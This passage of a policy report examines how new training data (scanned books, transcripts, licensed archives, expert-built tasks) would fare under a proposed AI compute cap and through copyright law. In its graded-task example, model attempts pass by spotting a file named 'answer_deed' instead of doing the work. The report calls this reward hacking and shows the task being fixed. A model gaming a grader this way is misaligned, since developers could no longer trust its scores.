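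Villalobos and colleagues also projected that language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing, but a halt would end that growth. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would need all 300 trillion tokens only for a run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 27,000 times the cap. To use them all within the cap, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 560 million parameters, far too small to make good use of so much text.

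So under the cap, developers of general-purpose models would run out of permitted compute long before they ran out of English web pages. Scanning ten million books, each the length of the parish histories, would produce 1.2 trillion tokens, enough for two-thirds of the 91-billion-parameter run. The two hundred parish histories would supply about one part in 76,000 of the same run's tokens. Because the cap fixes the total, every token from a scanned book would replace one the developer could have used from the existing stock. The scans would improve the model only if it learned more from them than from the text they replaced.

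For languages with little written material online, though, new text could matter for its quantity alone. *PashtoCorp* (2026) presents a corpus of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, a tiny fraction of what a training run at the cap could use, so a developer who wants a model to be good at Pashto may need every new source available. But it is hard to see better Pashto as a step towards superintelligence if the model can already do the same things in English.

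### What a new source adds

Since the amount of text is not the constraint, the case for restricting a new corpus has to rest on its content. A few recent projects have added new sources and reported some of the effects. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented language model whose developers converted a new collection of academic PDFs into plain text, which supplied 805 billion tokens, or 13.6 per cent of the pretraining mix. The developers include a source in pretraining only if it is large enough to affect the model at that scale. They keep small but valuable sources for midtraining, a later stage with a smaller and more selective mix. By that reasoning, the parish histories would be too small to matter in pretraining but might help in midtraining, where they would not be diluted by trillions of other tokens.

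The size of a data source is a poor guide to its usefulness. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports training a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of its sources, using 28 billion tokens each time, and scoring the models on the same early tests. It found little relation between how much text a source held and how good the text was. The final mix repeated one collection of open-access books six times but used only a quarter of the text from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a large collection of digitized natural-history literature.

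Testing a source by itself can also mislead. *Reading the News* (2026) reports an attempt to adapt a three-billion-parameter model to Swedish journalism by training it further on news articles. Training on the news articles alone made the model worse at editorial tasks, probably because it forgot some of what it already knew. The best result came from a mixture of news articles, code, English text and other Swedish text. The other Swedish text especially helped the model write quizzes, perhaps because it included detailed factual sources such as Wikipedia. A regulator who tested only the news corpus would have called it harmless. Testing the mixture would not have justified crediting the whole gain to the news, because the other text also helped.

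Another way to assess a source is to count the words found only there. By this measure, a small source can add more than a large one. In *PashtoCorp*, digitized books and government reports make up 0.6 per cent of the documents but supply 35 per cent of the distinct words, while radio news makes up 35.6 per cent of the documents and adds only 0.9 per cent of the vocabulary. New words do not necessarily bring new abilities, and some of the odd words in scanned books are presumably scanning errors.

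Compute efficiency gain does not describe this kind of contribution well, because it compares two ways of reaching the same result, and some results are out of reach without the right text. If the date of a village fire appears only in one parish history, a model can't learn it from web pages, however long it trains on them. Gundlach and colleagues allow for such cases by treating the gain as undefined when the older approach levels off below the target, as if reaching the target that way would take infinite compute. The volunteer's scans would have an unlimited efficiency gain on an exam about the village, but probably no measurable gain on OLMES.

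An official applying the 2025 agreement would learn little from either result. The agreement's test of "dramatically" less computing suits improvements like better filters. For most new corpora, the official would have to ask whether they make AI "significantly" more capable, which depends on how much of what a model learns from them carries over to other tasks. A village's history would mostly help a model answer questions about that village. A large set of worked engineering decisions might teach a model to plan, and the same could be true of some books or scientific measurements. Patel and Han end with a list of questions they would like answered, including what new, high-quality data adds to a model at the margin.

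## Digitizing books and transcribing recordings

Books and recordings, such as parish histories and old interviews, are an obvious source of such data because the material already exists. It only has to be converted into text that software can process. Libraries and AI companies convert books in much the same way, although they want the text for different reasons.

### From a printed page to a text file

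Harvard Library began digitizing its books with Google in 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe in *Institutional Books 1.0* how they turned those scans into a dataset for training language models.

The first step is to acquire the material. Harvard already owned the books, but the team had to retrieve the files from Google, which took at least 15 days. The team recovered 1,004,977 of the 1,075,899 volumes on Google's list, and they suspect that at least some of the others were never scanned.

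The next step is scanning. A camera can photograph an open book while someone turns the pages. Cutting off the spine and feeding the loose sheets through a machine is faster but destroys the book. Harvard's volumes came to 394 million pages, an average of 367 each.

Character recognition software then finds the lines of type in each image and identifies the letters. The usual measure of its accuracy is the character error rate, which is the number of letters an editor would have to insert, delete or replace, divided by the number in the correct text. A rate of 1 per cent spoils about one five-letter word in twenty. Measuring the rate requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a million books. Harvard's dataset instead includes two quality scores out of 100, one from Google and one from a program that checks whether stretches of text look like a real language. Both average about 88,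 which does not mean that 88 per cent of the letters are right. The two scores differ by about ten points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and the team could not fully explain why. Spot checks suggested that most of the text is fairly clean. Tables, graphs and sheet music often come out as nonsense.

Even when the software reads every letter correctly, page numbers and running heads turn up in the middle of sentences, and hyphens split words at the ends of lines. To repair the layout, Cargnelutti and colleagues had a language model label 235,168 lines from 5,000 sample pages by type, such as paragraph text, heading, page number or noise. They trained a very small classifier on those labels and ran it over 18 billion lines. Its labels matched the language model's only 71 per cent of the time, and it found fewer than 12 million page numbers and running heads in 335 million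 pages, which must contain many more. The team combined the classifier's labels with simple rules about position and punctuation. The whole job took about five days on one Apple chip.

To find duplicates, the team computed a fingerprint of each book from overlapping seven-character strings, so that nearly identical texts would share a fingerprint. They found 41,366 probable copies, 3.8 per cent of the collection, which they listed and left in the dataset.

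The last step is compiling metadata, such as each book's date and subject. The library's catalogue supplied a usable date for 68 per cent of the volumes, and most of those were published between 1820 and 1920. Another classifier assigned subjects. Literature and language make up 24 per cent of the collection, law 13 per cent and technology under 2 per cent. The team also checked copyright status in the records of HathiTrust, a shared repository of digitized library books, and released the 983,004 volumes it believed to be in the public domain.

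Most of the cost comes from handling paper. Court filings show that the AI company Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning what may have been millions of books. If $20 million covered two million books, each cost $10, or about three cents a page at Harvard's average length. The software that reads the scans costs far less. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, put the cost of converting a million PDF pages with its olmOCR program at under $200. At that price, reprocessing all of Harvard's page images would cost less than $80,000. Old scans can therefore yield better text each time the software improves.

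### The same files for different reasons

Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit copies of their work with the National Library of Norway. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the library has used those copies to digitize almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country.

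The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic describes how Anthropic bought and scanned books. In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team bought print books in bulk from distributors and retailers, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company called this Project Panama, and Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* quotes a planning document in which staff wrote that they did not want the work to become known.

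PDFs are already digital, but a PDF mainly records where each character sits on the page, and some hold only a photograph of the page. Software has to work out the reading order, much as it does for scanned books. Olmo 3's developers did this for their academic PDFs.

| Project | Reason for converting | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Google Books at first; a public dataset for AI from 2025 | Library books | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens |
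| National Library of Norway | A national collection under the deposit law | Books and newspapers | Almost all books in Norwegian, about 85 per cent of newspapers |
| Olmo 3 | Training an openly documented model | Academic PDFs | 805 billion tokens in the pretraining mix |
| Anthropic | A permanent company library, partly for training | Print books | Millions of scans, kept inside the company |

An inspector would find much the same contents in a file from any of the book projects: page images, text and a catalogue entry. The Harvard files changed purpose with little change in content. Google scanned the books years before anyone trained a large language model, and outside developers could get them only when the Harvard team published the text, under a noncommercial licence. A collection rule against scanning books for AI would not have applied to them, because the scanning in 2006 was not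 for AI and the release in 2025 involved no scanning.

Anthropic also had mixed purposes. It planned to keep every book indefinitely, including those it had decided not to train on, and it trained each model on only a fraction of the scans. Anthropic could therefore have claimed the *Frascati Manual*'s exclusion for general-purpose collection. In the copyright case, Judge William Alsup treated the library and the training as separate uses, but he had no reason to ask whether either was research.

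To make its books searchable, an archive has to acquire them, scan them, recognise the characters and catalogue the results. Layout repair is useful to archives too, because text-to-speech software may otherwise read page numbers aloud to blind readers in the middle of sentences. Archives and training corpora handle duplicates differently. A librarian records a second copy and usually keeps it, because it may have a different preface or a former owner's notes, while a developer wants to avoid training on the same text twice.

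The steps that serve only training come later. Anthropic's engineers looked through the library for languages, subjects and well-known authors, copied the books they thought best, and tested how models changed with more, fewer or different books. Software then removed headers and repeated text and converted the rest into tokens. The volunteer scanning the parish histories does none of this curation or preparation for a training run.

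### The ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. The company relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled on the main kinds of copy separately:

- Using copies of the books to train language models was fair use.
- Scanning print books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that the company had destroyed, saved space, made the text searchable and stayed inside the company.
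- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, and buying some of the same titles later did not excuse this.

He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages, but did not decide the status of other copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes besides training. The trial never took place because Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, as Landymore reports in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*. The settlement does not undo the ruling on bought books, but that ruling is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts.

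Another judge of the same court took a different view two days later in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors over books Meta had used to train its Llama models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) found for Meta, but only because the authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. The judge thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the models could flood the market with competing books.

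Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books. It would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce good prose, on engineers to improve bad examples, and on electricity for extra rounds of training. A compute cap would limit the extra training, which might make good books more valuable to a developer under a halt than they were to Anthropic. A ban on scanning could push developers towards hiring writers.

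### Testing what books add

Meta's staff wanted books for their length as well as their prose. One of the company's expert witnesses called them "long but consistent", a quality that helps a model learn to keep track of a long text. The best public experiment on whether this benefit shows up in test scores comes from Norway, where rights-holders had asked for compensation and the government wanted evidence of what their work contributed.

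De la Rosa and colleagues assembled two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from the web, public-domain books, government reports and other sources. The extended corpus added books and newspapers under publishers' control, for a total of 82 billion words. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps, or about 256 billion tokens, and compared the models on 28 tasks, ranging from reading comprehension to translation. Each training run took roughly 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just enough to need approval under the 2025 agreement.

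The extended model scored 6.7 per cent higher on average. To find out which material helped, the team gave the base model a further 10,000 steps of training on one subset at a time:

| Training data | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Extended corpus, from scratch | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Original Norwegian books and newspapers | +5.51% |
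| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because both models had the same amount of training. But the extended corpus also contained more foreign-language text, which the team added to keep the languages in proportion, so the protected works may not account for all of the gain. The models in the other rows had about a sixth more training than the base model, which could explain some of their gain. The smaller subsets must also have been repeated more often during training. Fiction came to only 5.3 billion words, so a model would have trained on the same novels several times, and that could account for part of the loss. The averages also combine quite different kinds of score, and the team used whichever prompt gave the best result on each task.

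The fiction model did write more varied prose, which the average doesn't show. Fiction might have ranked higher on a test suite with more creative writing.

The team also repeated the main comparison with models that started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, and the protected works made very little difference. Mistral's training data may already have included similar text, or extra text may help a model less once it has been trained on enough. This result matters more for a halt agreement than the 6.7 per cent does, because developers would already have capable models when a halt began. Training on written instructions also narrowed the gap, which suggests that other training can provide part of the advantage from books.

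The Kadrey litigation revealed that Meta had run ablations, tests that change one ingredient of a system to see how much it matters. According to dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training*, which draws on Business Insider, researchers replaced some of a model's training data with pirated books from the LibGen collection. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 4.5 per cent. Adding only fiction improved it by 6 per cent. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the gains reached 5.5 per cent.

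Replacing text is a good design for the question here, because a capped run involves the same trade-off. But two benchmarks are weak evidence of general ability, and the figures are a company's own, with no outside check. A 6 per cent gain on BoolQ also cannot be converted into a compute efficiency gain without knowing how quickly the score rises with compute.

Training on fiction helped Meta's model but hurt the Norwegian one, possibly because Meta mixed novels with other text while the Norwegian team trained on fiction alone at the end. Training on news alone had also hurt the Swedish journalism model. The tests may also measure different things.

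Another approach is to look for traces of particular books. The essay *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* discusses a study that asked models to fill in names missing from passages. Models did better on books in Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 titles. The essay accepts that result but objects to calling it better performance, because recalling a character's name is little evidence of an ability to reason or summarise. An official deciding whether a corpus made AI "significantly" more capable should not rely on this kind of test either.

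### From speech to text

A transcriber first splits a recording into short stretches and drops the music and long silences. Software turns each stretch into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. A neural network trained on recordings with known transcripts then predicts the words. Other software adds punctuation, marks who is speaking and records the time of each phrase.

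The standard measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or invented, divided by the number spoken. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has 9,000 words, so a rate of 5 per cent means 450 mistakes. Good systems have an error rate of about 2 per cent on clearly read English. They do much worse when people interrupt each other, and in languages with few transcribed recordings to learn from. Some also write fluent sentences where nobody spoke. These sentences are synthetic text by the test of where information comes from, because they come from the model rather than the recording.

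An oral historian wants a transcript with speakers' names and timings, so that they can find a passage and listen to it again. Someone preparing text for a language model can often discard the timings and may care less about an occasional wrong word.

In April 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used its speech recogniser, Whisper, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and had trained GPT-4 on the text. OpenAI made the transcripts for training, whatever the purpose of the original videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech contains 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. OpenAI charged outside developers $0.006 a minute for Whisper in 2023, so transcribing a million hours would have cost a customer $360,000.

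Twelve billion tokens of transcripts is small compared with the text used in large training runs. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, repeats a report that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text, so the transcripts would have been less than a thousandth of it. They would supply 0.7 per cent of the 1.8 trillion tokens in the largest run under the draft cap. About 49,000 of Harvard's volumes hold as much text. If the videos were worth transcribing, it was presumably for their content rather than the amount of text, since people explain things aloud that they never write down.

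Harvard's 242 billion tokens would make up about 13 per cent of the same run. The token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Counts for the whole Harvard collection, including the volumes still in copyright, range from 248 billion to 311 billion, so any rule written in tokens would have to name a tokenizer. Even a small developer could train a ten-billion-parameter model on about 70 per cent of the public-domain text without approval.

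A developer would need about 15 million newly scanned books the length of the parish histories to supply all the text for the run. At $10 a book, scanning them would cost $150 million, or 300 times the price of the sixteen H100 chips that could do the training. A halt would leave AI companies with a great deal of money that they could not spend on larger runs, and they could spend some of it on scanning.

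### Cameras on people, and recordings of elders

Robotics developers have begun paying people to wear cameras while they cook, fold laundry or pack boxes. These videos contain almost no speech, and the useful part is what the hands do, so counting spoken words would not measure how much training data they provide. If a developer kept one frame a second and turned each frame into 250 tokens, an hour of video would yield 900,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 from an hour of speech. A million hours of video would yield 900 billion tokens, half the number in the capped run.

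Commissioning a new recording is not conversion in the same sense as scanning a book, since the recording exists only because someone paid for it. Footage for a robot that folds laundry would probably be exempt under the 2025 agreement as work on a specific application. A developer who used the same footage to teach a general-purpose model how objects move would find the exemption harder to claim.

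A project at the other end of the scale might start with a linguist's 200 hours of recordings in a language that only a few elderly people still speak. Speech recognition software is of little use at first because it wasn't trained on the language. The linguist goes through the recordings phrase by phrase with a speaker, and an hour of tape can take dozens of hours of work. The project might produce a dictionary, a grammar and stories for the speakers' grandchildren. At the same rates as before, the transcripts would contain 1.8 million words, or 2.4 million tokens. That is a tenth the size of the parish histories, and nobody would expect it to make a frontier model noticeably more capable.

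The linguist's tools are harder to classify than the recordings. After transcribing the first 20 hours by hand, the linguist might train a recogniser on them to produce rough drafts of the rest. That is a small model for a specific application, and the 2025 agreement would not restrict it. But a colleague might then invent a way for recognisers to learn a language from two hours of transcripts, and the same technique might let general-purpose models learn from much less text. Scher and colleagues worry about this kind of data efficiency, so the method might count as restricted research even though the recordings would not.

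## Licensing archives and the use of copyright to slow AI

Scanning a book or transcribing an interview produces a new file, but licensing an archive usually doesn't, because the publisher already holds the text in digital form. The contract changes who may use the text, for what purpose and how they receive it. Ithaka S+R, a research group that advises libraries and universities, follows such contracts in academic publishing. Its *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* describes what the developer buys as "easy, reliable, and legal access".

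### What a training licence contains

A developer can buy a snapshot, which is a copy of the archive as it stands that day, or a feed that delivers new articles as they appear. Feed buyers are mostly paying for up-to-date articles. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (2025) lists a 2025 contract under which the French company Mistral gets about 2,300 stories a day from the news agency AFP for its chatbot. At 500 words a story, that is about 560 million tokens a year, or 0.03 per cent of the largest run under the draft cap.

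The contract also specifies whether the text may be used for training or only for retrieval, in which a finished model looks up an article while answering a question. It sets the price, how long the arrangement lasts, and whether the publisher may sell the same text to others. Digiday's *Media Briefing* (2026) reports that the price is a lump sum, a payment for each use, or a mixture.

The best-documented deals vary considerably. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* gives the terms of a large news contract, and Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, lists many others, including one between Amazon and the British newspaper group Reach. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed in The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research* that it had sold access to Microsoft. Wiley, another academic publisher,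 described its customers to investors in the *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

| Buyer and seller | Permitted use | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and News Corp, 2026 | Current articles in AI products; archives for training | At least three years; up to $50 million a year |
| Amazon and Reach, 2026 | Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant | Payment by use |
| Microsoft and Taylor & Francis, 2024 | Improving AI systems | Non-exclusive; over $10 million for initial access |
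| Four language-model developers and Wiley | Training | Most are repeat customers |
| 19 companies and Wiley | Feeds for AI research tools | Typically six figures a year for one collection |

Training licences tend to bring in money once. Only $8 million of the $49 million that Wiley earned from AI in its 2026 financial year was recurring. A developer that has trained on a snapshot of an archive needs the archive less afterwards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee note that there is no practical way to remove a particular work from a trained model. The effects of a three-year licence can therefore last as long as the model does.

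Publishers' licensing deals are also shifting from training towards retrieval. Rob Kelly, a media analyst who has logged 99 deals, told The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training featured in the vast majority of those announced in 2024 but is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 per cent. In October 2026, Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reported a pay-per-use scheme that lets AI agents consult the scientific literature. At 8,000 tokens each, the 20 million papers would fill about 9 per cent of the largest training run allowed under the cap, but agents can read them without any training. A model could become more useful to a chemist this way during a halt, and neither a compute cap nor a rule against training on the papers would prevent it.

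### Scraped, paywalled and unpublished archives

Whether a licence makes a model more capable depends on what text the developer already had. Suppose a newspaper has left its website open to crawlers for ten years, and a developer has already trained on the articles. A licence protects the developer from a lawsuit, but the next model trains on the same articles and learns roughly what the last one did, perhaps with a small benefit from cleaner files and reliable dates.

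Licensing a paywalled archive gives a developer new text if the developer really lacked access to it. Training licences often include paywalled articles, and for a scientific publisher those may be most of the catalogue. But a paywall is poor evidence that the text is new to a developer, and the same contract could give new text to one developer and none to another. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate collections before it bought any. In Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping*, Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times says that companies still hire scraping services to get behind paywalls.

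The gain may be modest even when the text is new. Wiley also sells licences for 41 other publishers, which together have nearly 100,000 book titles. If those books were as long as the parish histories, they would contain 12 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the largest capped run. In the Norwegian experiment, publishers' books and newspapers hardly helped when the team started from an existing model.

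Unpublished archives could add more, because no crawler or pirate has copied them. Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors that the company holds peer-review records and research protocols that show "how studies were designed, not just what they found". A journal article contains the finished argument, but the peer-review records also show where a referee found a weak step and how the authors repaired it. A model that learned to find weak steps could use the skill in fields that the archive never mentions. That kind of transfer might make AI "significantly" more capable under the 2025 agreement. An engineering firm's design reviews and abandoned drafts could be valuable for the same reason.

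Kissner was promoting the company's assets, and he did not say that any AI developer had licensed the reviews for training. Referees also usually write in confidence, which might stop a publisher from selling their reports. A large effect is plausible but untested. Still, this is the only case where a licence clearly counts as creating a new corpus, since no developer could have collected the material from the web, lawfully or not.

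### Copyright as a brake

If developers need other people's text, its owners might be able to slow them down. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that stops the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 until someone can guarantee their safety. PauseAI (2024) also lists other measures that would slow development, including a ban on training on copyrighted material. It says the ban would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence.

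The argument for using copyright to slow AI is that copyright attaches to a work when its author creates it, so it covers most recent books, journalism and web pages, including much of the best training text. Developers who couldn't freely use these works would have to train on less text or worse text, or spend time negotiating for permission. Enforcement needs no new institution, because courts already exist and authors have their own reason to sue. Governments that would never agree to halt AI research might still be willing to protect their writers.

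A "ban" on training with copyrighted works could forbid it even when the author consents, or it could require developers to get permission, which is how copyright normally works. The usual objection, that rich companies will simply pay, applies only to a permission rule.

Recent prices roughly indicate what developers would pay. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to $1.5 billion for 482,460 works (Gary, 2026, *Accord Anthropic : scolaires et universitaires veulent leur part du gâteau*). At that rate, about $3,100 a work, the 15 million books needed to fill the largest capped run would cost $47 billion. But the settlement compensated authors for piracy, and ordinary licences seem much cheaper. Wiley's service for other publishers earned $19 million in a year. Dividing that by its 100,000 titles gives $190 each, or just under $3 billion for the run. This estimate is crude, because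 the catalogue includes journals and videos and developers may have licensed only part of it.

A large AI company could pay $3 billion but a university could not, so a permission rule might concentrate AI development in a few firms. That would conflict with PauseAI's hope of slowing inequality. A supporter could reply that a few firms are easier to monitor than many, and that a bill of this size would still slow AI development.

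Getting permission might slow developers more than paying for it, because nobody can negotiate separately with the owners of billions of web pages. Book publishers, however, are making permission easier to get. In March 2026 a British non-profit that represents more than 4,500 publishers announced a collective licence, with an online store from which AI companies could obtain the works. Publishers' Licensing Services' *PLS offers new collective AI licensing opportunity to publishers* (2026) presents it as a way to pay authors and publishers fairly. Copyright will slow developers less if such schemes work well.

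Developers would also have text that needs no permission, such as Harvard's public-domain books and openly licensed corpora. They could generate more with existing models, drawing on what those models learned from copyrighted works before the ban. Public-domain books are mostly about a century old, so training a new model on them would teach it little current science. As in Norway, though, protected text would probably matter much less to developers who can build on an existing model, and many of those models would remain after a halt.

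A shortage of text might also push developers toward reinforcement learning on graded tasks, which needs far less copyrighted writing than pretraining does. That shift would count against the proposal for anyone who considers a system trained to achieve goals more dangerous than one trained to predict text.

### What the courts are deciding

American law has not yet settled whether developers need permission. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave the first federal appellate ruling on fair use in AI training, in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a search engine for judicial opinions and trained it on memoranda that a contractor had written from headnotes, the short summaries in Thomson Reuters' rival Westlaw service. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court held that this was not fair use, partly because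 ROSS used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did. The court left open whether training a generative model is fair use.

The court also found that ROSS had harmed a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contrasts this with the June 2025 Californian rulings in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, where the judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, every licence a publisher sells becomes some evidence that such a market exists, and so a reason to make other developers pay.

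On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked the judge in a large group of New York cases against it to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found no decision by 5 November. The US Justice Department filed a statement in the same litigation and, according to the Third Circuit, argued that training is transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose. The government whose support a halt would most need is therefore arguing against one of the proposed ways to slow AI.

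ROSS's defeat also shows that copyright is poorly suited to the aims of a halt. ROSS lost because its narrow legal search tool competed with its source, yet the 2025 agreement would probably permit that tool as a specific application. A general-purpose model has a better claim to be transformative because it does so many other things. The Meta judge's concern about flooded markets would partly correct this, but it is still based on lost sales, which are a poor measure of danger.

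Copyright lawsuits are also slow. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and six years later ROSS has closed and the courts have not yet set damages. Owners can change their minds, too. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, Tobitt reports, and Kelly expects The New York Times to do the same. These owners were protecting their income, so once a developer pays them, they have no reason to care how capable its model becomes.

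EU law lets anyone mine works to which they have lawful access unless the owner has opted out, and it has a separate exception for scientific research by universities, libraries and similar bodies. Lawyers disagree about whether these exceptions cover generative AI. Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, asks governments to make clear that they do not. The British government said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out and would gather more evidence before changing the law, according to Gary (2026), in *Royaume-Uni : les éditeurs aménagent une licence pour encadrer l’IA*. If courts in one country restrain a developer, it may be able to train in another. Governments could prevent this with a common copyright rule, but if they can agree on one to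 slow AI, they could agree to restrict training directly.

Some critics object to the indirectness on principle, and think people who want to stop powerful AI should argue for that openly. PauseAI does state its purpose, and laws often serve several ends. Authors may deserve payment whatever one believes about superintelligence. In practice, officials who rely on copyright have to win arguments about originality and markets, and will lose whenever those arguments favour the developer, so copyright might delay some projects but can't replace a research restriction.

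### Procurement or research

A publisher that licenses ten million articles to an AI developer runs no experiments and improves no methods, so it is hard to see the licensing as research under either version of Article VIII. For the developer, buying the licence is much like buying chips. The ban on procuring prohibited research would apply only if the articles were meant for a forbidden project.

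Copyright law also gives the parties a reason to describe the same work differently to different authorities. Under American fair use, research is one of the purposes that can justify copying, and EU law has an exception for scientific research. A university that assembles an archive for training would call the project research before a copyright judge, but general-purpose collection to an inspector enforcing a halt.

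Some of the work around a licence could still be research. Before agreeing a price, a developer might train several small models with and without a sample of the archive and compare their scores. That is an experiment on training data, and the results could show what kinds of text to buy next. A rule that covered only the signing of licences would miss it. If negotiators wanted to keep an unpublished archive out of general-purpose models, a rule on how the archive may be used would be more direct, and it would resemble clauses that publishers already write. Such clauses are not easy to enforce. In a comment below *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to LLMs* (Schonfeld, 2024), one publisher said it had received an assurance that the model would only learn from its content, but did not know how anyone would monitor that.

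ROSS, by contrast, paid for new training material. After Thomson Reuters refused its request for a licence, as The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts, ROSS paid a contractor for roughly 25,000 memoranda. Each paired a legal question with passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. The judgments were public and the headnotes already existed, but the questions and labels were created for ROSS.

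## Paying experts for demonstrations, ratings and graded tasks

AI companies buy material like the ROSS memoranda on a far larger scale. They pay lawyers, doctors, programmers and historians to write questions, answers and marking schemes that few people would want if there were no model to train. There are four main products:

| Product | What the expert supplies | How developers train with it |
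|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A prompt and a good answer to it | The model learns to predict the expert's answer, token by token |
| Comparison | A judgment that one answer is better than another | A second model learns to predict such judgments, and its scores then reward the first |
| Rubric | A list of points that a good answer should contain | Another language model marks answers against the list, and the marks are the reward |
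| Graded task | A problem, a way to score attempts, and often the software to attempt it in | The model tries many times, and high-scoring attempts earn a reward |

Comparisons are popular because an expert can judge an answer faster than write one. The second model, called a reward model, gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual formula, an expert prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the expert should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Once the scores fit the experts' choices, the reward model can score millions of answers that no expert has read.

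Graded tasks are the most elaborate product. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter. They describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal in which a model can practise. One copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks. A programming environment often contains only one task, because preparing a code repository is fairly cheap.

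### From a historian's brief to a reward

Suppose a developer finds that its model reads old deeds well but makes mistakes when two sources disagree about who owned a field. The developer's supplier asks a historian of land records for problems that require weighing conflicting evidence and have one defensible answer.

The historian puts fourteen documents in a folder, including extracts from two parish histories. The prompt asks who owned a certain field in 1840 and which document proves it. An attempt passes only if it gives the right owner and the right deed. An engineer then sets up an environment where the model can open and search the files and submit an answer.

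A second historian solves the problem without seeing the reference answer. If the two answers differ, the task goes back for repair. The supplier then has a model attempt the task 64 times, and eleven attempts pass. Eight of those involved no historical work, because someone had named the crucial file "answer_deed" and the model could identify it by name. Scoring well without doing the task is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of quality.

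After the engineer renames the file, three of 64 attempts pass (4.7 per cent), which is a useful level of difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and the founder of one environment company pointed out that a task with no passes may be impossible.

Training scores each attempt relative to the others. In a common method called GRPO, each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0. The software subtracts the average, 0.047, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.21, which gives each success a value of about +4.5 and each failure about −0.2. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts had failed, every value would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. When the pass rate reaches perhaps 70 per cent, the developer may drop the task and move on to harder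 ones.

The historian never explains how to weigh conflicting sources. The model learns a method by trial and error, which may differ from the historian's. The folder, question and answer are a new corpus because their information comes from the documents and the historian, while the 64 attempts are machine-generated. An inspector who looked only at the historian's files would see very little text.

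Most graded tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A buyer who wants to keep a set of tasks from competitors pays four or five times as much.

### The size of the trade

The best-known suppliers are Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor. They disclose little about their finances except when raising money, so the figures are best read with some caution.

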